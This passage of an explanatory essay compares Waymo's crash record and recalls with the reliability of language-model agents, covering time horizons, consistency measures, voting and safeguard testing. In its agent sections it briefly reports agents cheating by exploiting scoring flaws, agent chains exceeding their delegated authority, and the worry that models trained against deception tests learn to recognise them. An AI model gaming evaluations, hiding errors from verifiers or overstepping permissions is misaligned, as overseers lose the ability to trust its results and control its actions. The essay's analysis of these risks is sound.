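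Waymo researchers simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because driving sober and within the speed limit is enough to avoid many crashes that people start. The simulation starts from crashes that people had, so it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

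### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, which is a lower standard than a careful driver, and the average includes people in old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect of replacing today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In the example given earlier, careful drivers crashed 56% as often as the average. That figure is only an illustration, but if it held for serious crashes, careful drivers would have had about 32 of them over Waymo's mileage, more than ten times Waymo's three. Waymo would then probably meet Britain's "careful and competent" standard on this measure.

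The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Having newer cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

Waymo publishes its mileage, its list of crashes and the data behind its benchmarks, so critics who distrust any company's analysis of its own product can repeat the calculation. Waymo would also struggle to hide a serious crash, because the police and the other people involved would know about it, and NHTSA can act against a company that fails to report one. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check because it comes from the company's own records.

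Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its car. Its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an inflated airbag fell by the same 82% as crashes with an injury.

Another objection is that robotaxis could add so much traffic that crashes increase overall. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% for this to happen, which understates its case. If robotaxis have 0.18 times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, they would have to drive more than 5.6 miles (1/0.18) for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. That is possible if nearly all the passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, but unlikely if many would have driven or called a taxi.

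The data also cover only surface streets in five areas with little snow. Waymo's benchmark comes from the same areas, so the comparison is fair there, but the result may not hold elsewhere. Waymo has said it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison.

The most important omission is harm that doesn't appear as a crash involving a Waymo car. A crash counts if another car hits a robotaxi that has stopped in the road, but not if the other car swerves to avoid the robotaxi and hits a cyclist, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact. Delaying an ambulance or driving past a school bus while children are getting off doesn't count either.

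### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo programmed its cars to follow this rule, but also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

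The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus and past its stop arm while students were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour. The company filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and said that no collisions had occurred.

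The school district in Austin reported five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, after the company had told it about the software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The district had recorded 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined.

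The robotaxi mentioned earlier passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the fix. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

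This incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The car had stopped correctly and requested help as designed, but a person gave it the wrong answer. A test for the August software fault would not have revealed this problem.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

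The fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, but almost a year passed between the repair and the start of the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, for example, the weekly number would have fallen from about two to less than one, even though most incidents came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked better than the first, but citations depend on someone noticing the violation.

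### Closed freeway lanes

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) dates Waymo's first public freeway rides to November 2025. The first reported trouble with closed lanes came five months later, in Phoenix. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about planned closures.

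On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo took its cars off the freeways again, a day after suspending all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and cars that drove into flooded areas.

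Waymo issued a recall in June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two events that California's regulator emphasised. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to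 swerve in front of it.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the restriction six days later. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier corrections had not kept them out of construction zones. To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but continued its service on surface streets.

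Later that month the company filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second problem with a software update. It had no such fix for the first, so for the time being it kept the cars off freeways.

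The recalls cover different numbers of vehicles because the fleet was growing and the problems affected different cars. The June recall covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, while each of the November recalls covered the whole driverless fleet of 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for November, apparently repeating the June figure. The school-bus query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the 3,067 in the original recall, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of them.

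Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. But 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, the chance of a collision in each one could be as high as about one in four. They were probably not independent, since several cars made the same mistake on the same day. Road workers were on foot in some of these lanes, so the DMV had good reason to act before someone was hurt.

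### Other companies

Waymo's results may not hold for other robotaxis, which have different sensors, software and safeguards. Comparing companies requires the number of crashes at each level of severity, the number of miles driven without a human driver, and a human benchmark for the same streets. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not total mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone.

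Companies testing in California reported to the state more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, 4.2 million of them driverless, according to the California State Assembly. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's areas, people would have fewer than one serious crash in 4.2 million miles. Even if a single rival of Waymo had driven all those miles without a serious crash, that record would hardly distinguish a very safe car from an average one. Human drivers would have about 16 crashes with any injury over the same distance, so companies could compare injury crashes much sooner.

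Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car. Miles driven with an employee present can't be compared with rider-only miles, because the employee may prevent crashes that the software would have caused. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, operates driverless taxis in Wuhan and other cities. An analyst would need to compare these taxis with human drivers in the same cities, because human drivers' injury-crash rate differs more than threefold even between Phoenix and San Francisco.

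David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for releasing detailed crash and mileage data and hoped that other companies would do the same. Until they do, nobody can rank the companies fairly. Their records can differ greatly. Cruise once had permission to carry passengers in California without a driver, as Waymo does, but lost its driverless permits after the dragging incident in San Francisco.

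### Why a safer fleet repeats a mistake

A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeat the same mistake many times, as long as the mistake rarely injures anyone. A person who drove into a construction zone and found workers ahead would probably be careful for years, but human drivers as a group don't learn this way. Five of them passed the same school bus in Austin one morning, and ticketing one would not have taught the others to stop.

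Waymo can correct a mistake in all its cars with one update, but until the update arrives, every car can repeat the mistake. On a single day in May, seven cars drove into closed lanes because they were running the same program in much the same situation. In a common-cause failure like this, a mistake can multiply across a fleet before anyone has time to respond.

The company responded fairly quickly, finishing the update eight weeks after the first known school-bus case. But the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take more than 1,200 years to travel as far. A fleet can therefore learn in less time than a person but need many more miles to do so.

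Waymo's engineers also have to find the right cause. A person who understands that children may be crossing has a reason to wait, whatever led to the first mistake. After the engineers corrected a conflict between two of the software's goals, a car passed a bus because an assistant misread the scene. On the freeways, the cars first ignored signs at closed ramps and later drove between cones. Each repair can work as intended without preventing the same dangerous act from happening for another reason. To find out whether the larger problem is shrinking, the company and its regulators have to track how often such acts recur per mile, whatever the cause.

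This is more urgent because Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, according to reports linked by Claims Journal. If its cars returned to the freeways and had incidents at the same rate per car, there would be about 55 closed-lane incidents in six weeks, compared with 11 in six weeks last autumn.

The average crash rate and the repeated mistakes call for different decisions. Waymo's crash data strongly support letting its cars continue on the surface streets where it collected the data. The data contain no evidence about closed freeway lanes, where the cars kept making a dangerous mistake after a recall. California made this distinction when it took the cars off freeways but let the rest of the service continue.

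## Do language-model agents face the same limits?

A driverless taxi does one job on streets its makers chose, and its mileage is recorded. A language-model agent may both repair software and answer refund requests. Companies rarely specify which tasks, tools and inputs an agent should handle, so most agents have no equivalent of a driverless car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to operate. Without that specification, nobody can tell whether a test covered the conditions in which the agent is used.

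An agent's exposure is also harder to count than a car's miles, and the choice of unit matters. One possible unit is the tool call, in which an agent operates another program, such as a search engine or a payment system. If one call in 10,000 does harm, an agent that makes 20 calls per task does harm in one task out of 500, while one that makes 200 does harm in one out of 50.

Agents have one large advantage over cars because they can often work on a copy of the files, test the result and start again if it is wrong, whereas a car can't undo a mistake at a junction. Agents lose this advantage when they take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database that has no backup.

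### How small errors add up

A long task resembles a machine whose parts are in series. If any error ruins the task and the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Error rate per step needed for 99% success overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 10,000 |
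| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 1 in 100 million |

The agents of early 2025 seemed to fail in this way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that they struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

But the calculation treats every error as final, and an agent can correct some of its errors. If it makes an error at a rate e per step and repairs a share c of its errors in time,

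P(success) = [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 95% of those errors will complete a 100-step task 95% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none. It would still almost certainly fail a task of a million steps, and to complete one reliably it would have to repair all but one in a million of its errors.

How many errors an agent can repair depends on the feedback it gets. A program that crashes produces an error message, but nothing marks a wrong figure in a report as wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

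### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. Its testers run an agent six times on each of more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below shows what the 80% horizon would be if an agent's fatal errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, as machine failures do on the level stretch of the bathtub curve. It would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, since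 ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.1 hours |
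| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

All six models have a shorter 80% horizon than a constant error rate would produce. Random slips alone can't explain this, because the models fail too many short tasks and succeed at too many long ones. A likely reason is that many failures come from something in the task that the agent can't do, just as an image classifier always misclassifies certain images. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

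METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Extending the curve for Claude Mythos Preview to 99% gives a rough estimate of three and a half minutes. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, which double roughly every four months. If that is right, the 99% horizon would take about three years to reach today's 50% horizon of 17 hours.

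*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still do worse than people on work that requires judgement.

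The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly affect the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

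Some agents also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while real work often depends on things that only an experienced colleague knows. OpenAI has measured how its agents perform on its own researchers' work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents can complete without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They do well at checking on training runs but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving the software for running models.

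The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that the 80% horizon extrapolated from METR's tests is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for the same models, which is only about 12 minutes by Naam's figures.

Critics have replied that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests as written, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its measured 80% horizon. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of what the models can do. But a manager who assigns a task also doesn't know whether it is possible, so the lower figure may be a better guide to what happens in an office.

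### The same task five times

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose a steady agent solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every attempt, while an erratic one solves each of the 100 tasks on three attempts out of five. Both have a 60% success rate. A company could give the steady agent only the tasks it can do, but the erratic agent may fail tomorrow at a task it completed today. If its attempts are independent, it has only an 8% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

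Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed twelve measures to capture such differences, in four groups:

| Dimension | What the measures compare or score |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
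| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For example, they measure the consistency of outcomes by taking the share of runs in which the agent solves a task, p, and averaging this quantity over all the tasks:

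C = (2p − 1)²

The steady agent scores 1 because p is always 1 or 0. The erratic agent scores 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.

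Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had previously solved, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever they could. The agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request.

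The newest models did break fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better than earlier models' at separating successes from failures. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Serious violations were rare, but there were only 130 runs (26 tasks, each attempted five times). By the rule of three, even 130 independent runs without a serious violation would show only that the rate is at most about 2%.

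The formula for consistency may explain part of the slow progress. A model that fails a task every time scores 1, the same as a model that always succeeds. A better model that solves the task on half of its attempts has higher accuracy than the one that always fails, but its consistency is zero. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task, but some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time.

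The researchers acknowledge other limits to their study. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark. Another language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Turning off the randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other recent models.

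A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as models become more capable. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can truthfully express complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. For a fixed job, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. An agent that solves each of an airline's routine requests 99.9% of the time has a consistency score of 0.996, so the airline has little need to measure consistency separately. But companies tend to give better agents harder work and less supervision, and the difference between steady and erratic failure still matters in those cases.

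### Checks and votes

A company can make an agent's work more reliable without improving the model, by paying for more attempts and checking them. Checks work best when they divide a long task into short parts. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a perfect test can tell whether the work is correct. If the company tests only the finished task, the agent will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If the company can test the work after every ten steps and repeat only the parts that fail, the agent will need about 1,100 steps on average.

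Real tests are imperfect. Suppose that an agent is right 90% of the time, and a verifier, which may be another model, accepts 99% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share of wrong ones is

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%

Where no test exists, several attempts can vote. If three independent attempts are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong is

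3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. A task with 100 such steps would succeed 97% of the time instead of 37%, for three times the cost. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits a calculation better than an essay. The attempts must also have no effect until the vote is over, or the customer may receive three refunds.

### A million moves without an error

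*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025, shows that voting can help keep a system accurate over a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

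MAKER made a separate call to a small language model for each vote on a move. The model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

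If each vote is independently right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree with each other, the chance that a wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ]

If a model is wrong 0.2% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 124 million. The chance of completing all the moves without an error is then about 99%. With only one attempt at each move, the model would almost certainly make an error within the first few thousand moves.

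The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A few numbers describe the whole situation, so no call needs the history of the game. Each move has one right answer, a program can check exactly whether two answers match, and nothing changes during the voting. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. A programmer could solve the same puzzle without error in a few lines of code. The experiment shows that unreliable steps can make up a very reliable process, but most office work can't be split into a million small questions with exact answers.

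### When the copies agree on a wrong answer

Votes from copies of one model are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The copies learned from the same text and have the same parameters, so they may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Suppose each of three copies is still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of these errors come from a cause that affects all copies at once. The majority is then wrong about once in 800 votes, instead of once in 3,400 if all errors were independent. Even with 100 copies, it would be wrong once in 1,000, just as extra sensors hardly help in fog. In the Towers of Hanoi, a single position that reliably misled the model would have ruined the run. Voting would not have helped with the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

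Using different models can help, though Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without sharing any code. New information helps more. A second agent that rereads the first agent's summary may repeat its error, but running the program or looking up the original invoice can reveal it. Pan and colleagues warn that an extra agent that adds no new information may even lose details in the handover.

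Permissions can also get lost when agents delegate work to each other. In experiments that Pan and colleagues describe, some chains of agents exceeded their authority more often as the chains grew longer, even when they completed more tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every important action against the original permission and restricting an agent's access as one would an untrusted program's.

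### What a refinery engineer would ask

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) describes AI development from the perspective of a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. MIRI is a research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, and most of the review is about human extinction. The review compares a 5–10% probability from a survey of AI researchers with the limits that refineries use, though it concedes that the comparison is loose. The working habits it describes are useful whether or not one accepts that estimate.

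One habit is to look for hidden failures. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, but a flat spare tyre stays hidden until somebody needs it. The safeguards around an agent can fail in the same way. A company may discover that its backups are unreadable only after an agent has deleted the originals. Engineers deal with this by testing safeguards at regular intervals. If a safeguard breaks at a rate λ and engineers test and repair it after every interval T, it is out of order for a share of the time equal to about

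λT / 2

A backup system that breaks once in ten years is unavailable about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly and about 0.4% if it is tested monthly.

One concern is that AI developers may be turning visible failures into hidden ones. If they train a model until it passes every test for deception, they may be teaching it to recognise the tests. Similarly, if a company trains an agent against its verifier, the agent may learn to make errors that the verifier accepts.

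Refinery engineers also record the risk before a safeguard, the safeguard itself and the residual risk. The author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. For a single agent, the calculation can be as short as the earlier one for excessive refunds, where a server check blocked 99 out of 100 attempts, but each figure needs evidence.

Finally, according to the author, mature industries don't begin an operation until they can show that it is safe enough. Rabanser and colleagues propose a milder standard for agents, which requires more reliability the more independently an agent acts. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful for drafting refunds that an employee approves, but it shouldn't issue them by itself. The employee is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people who approve correct refunds all day may stop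 checking them, as the safety driver in Tempe stopped watching the road.
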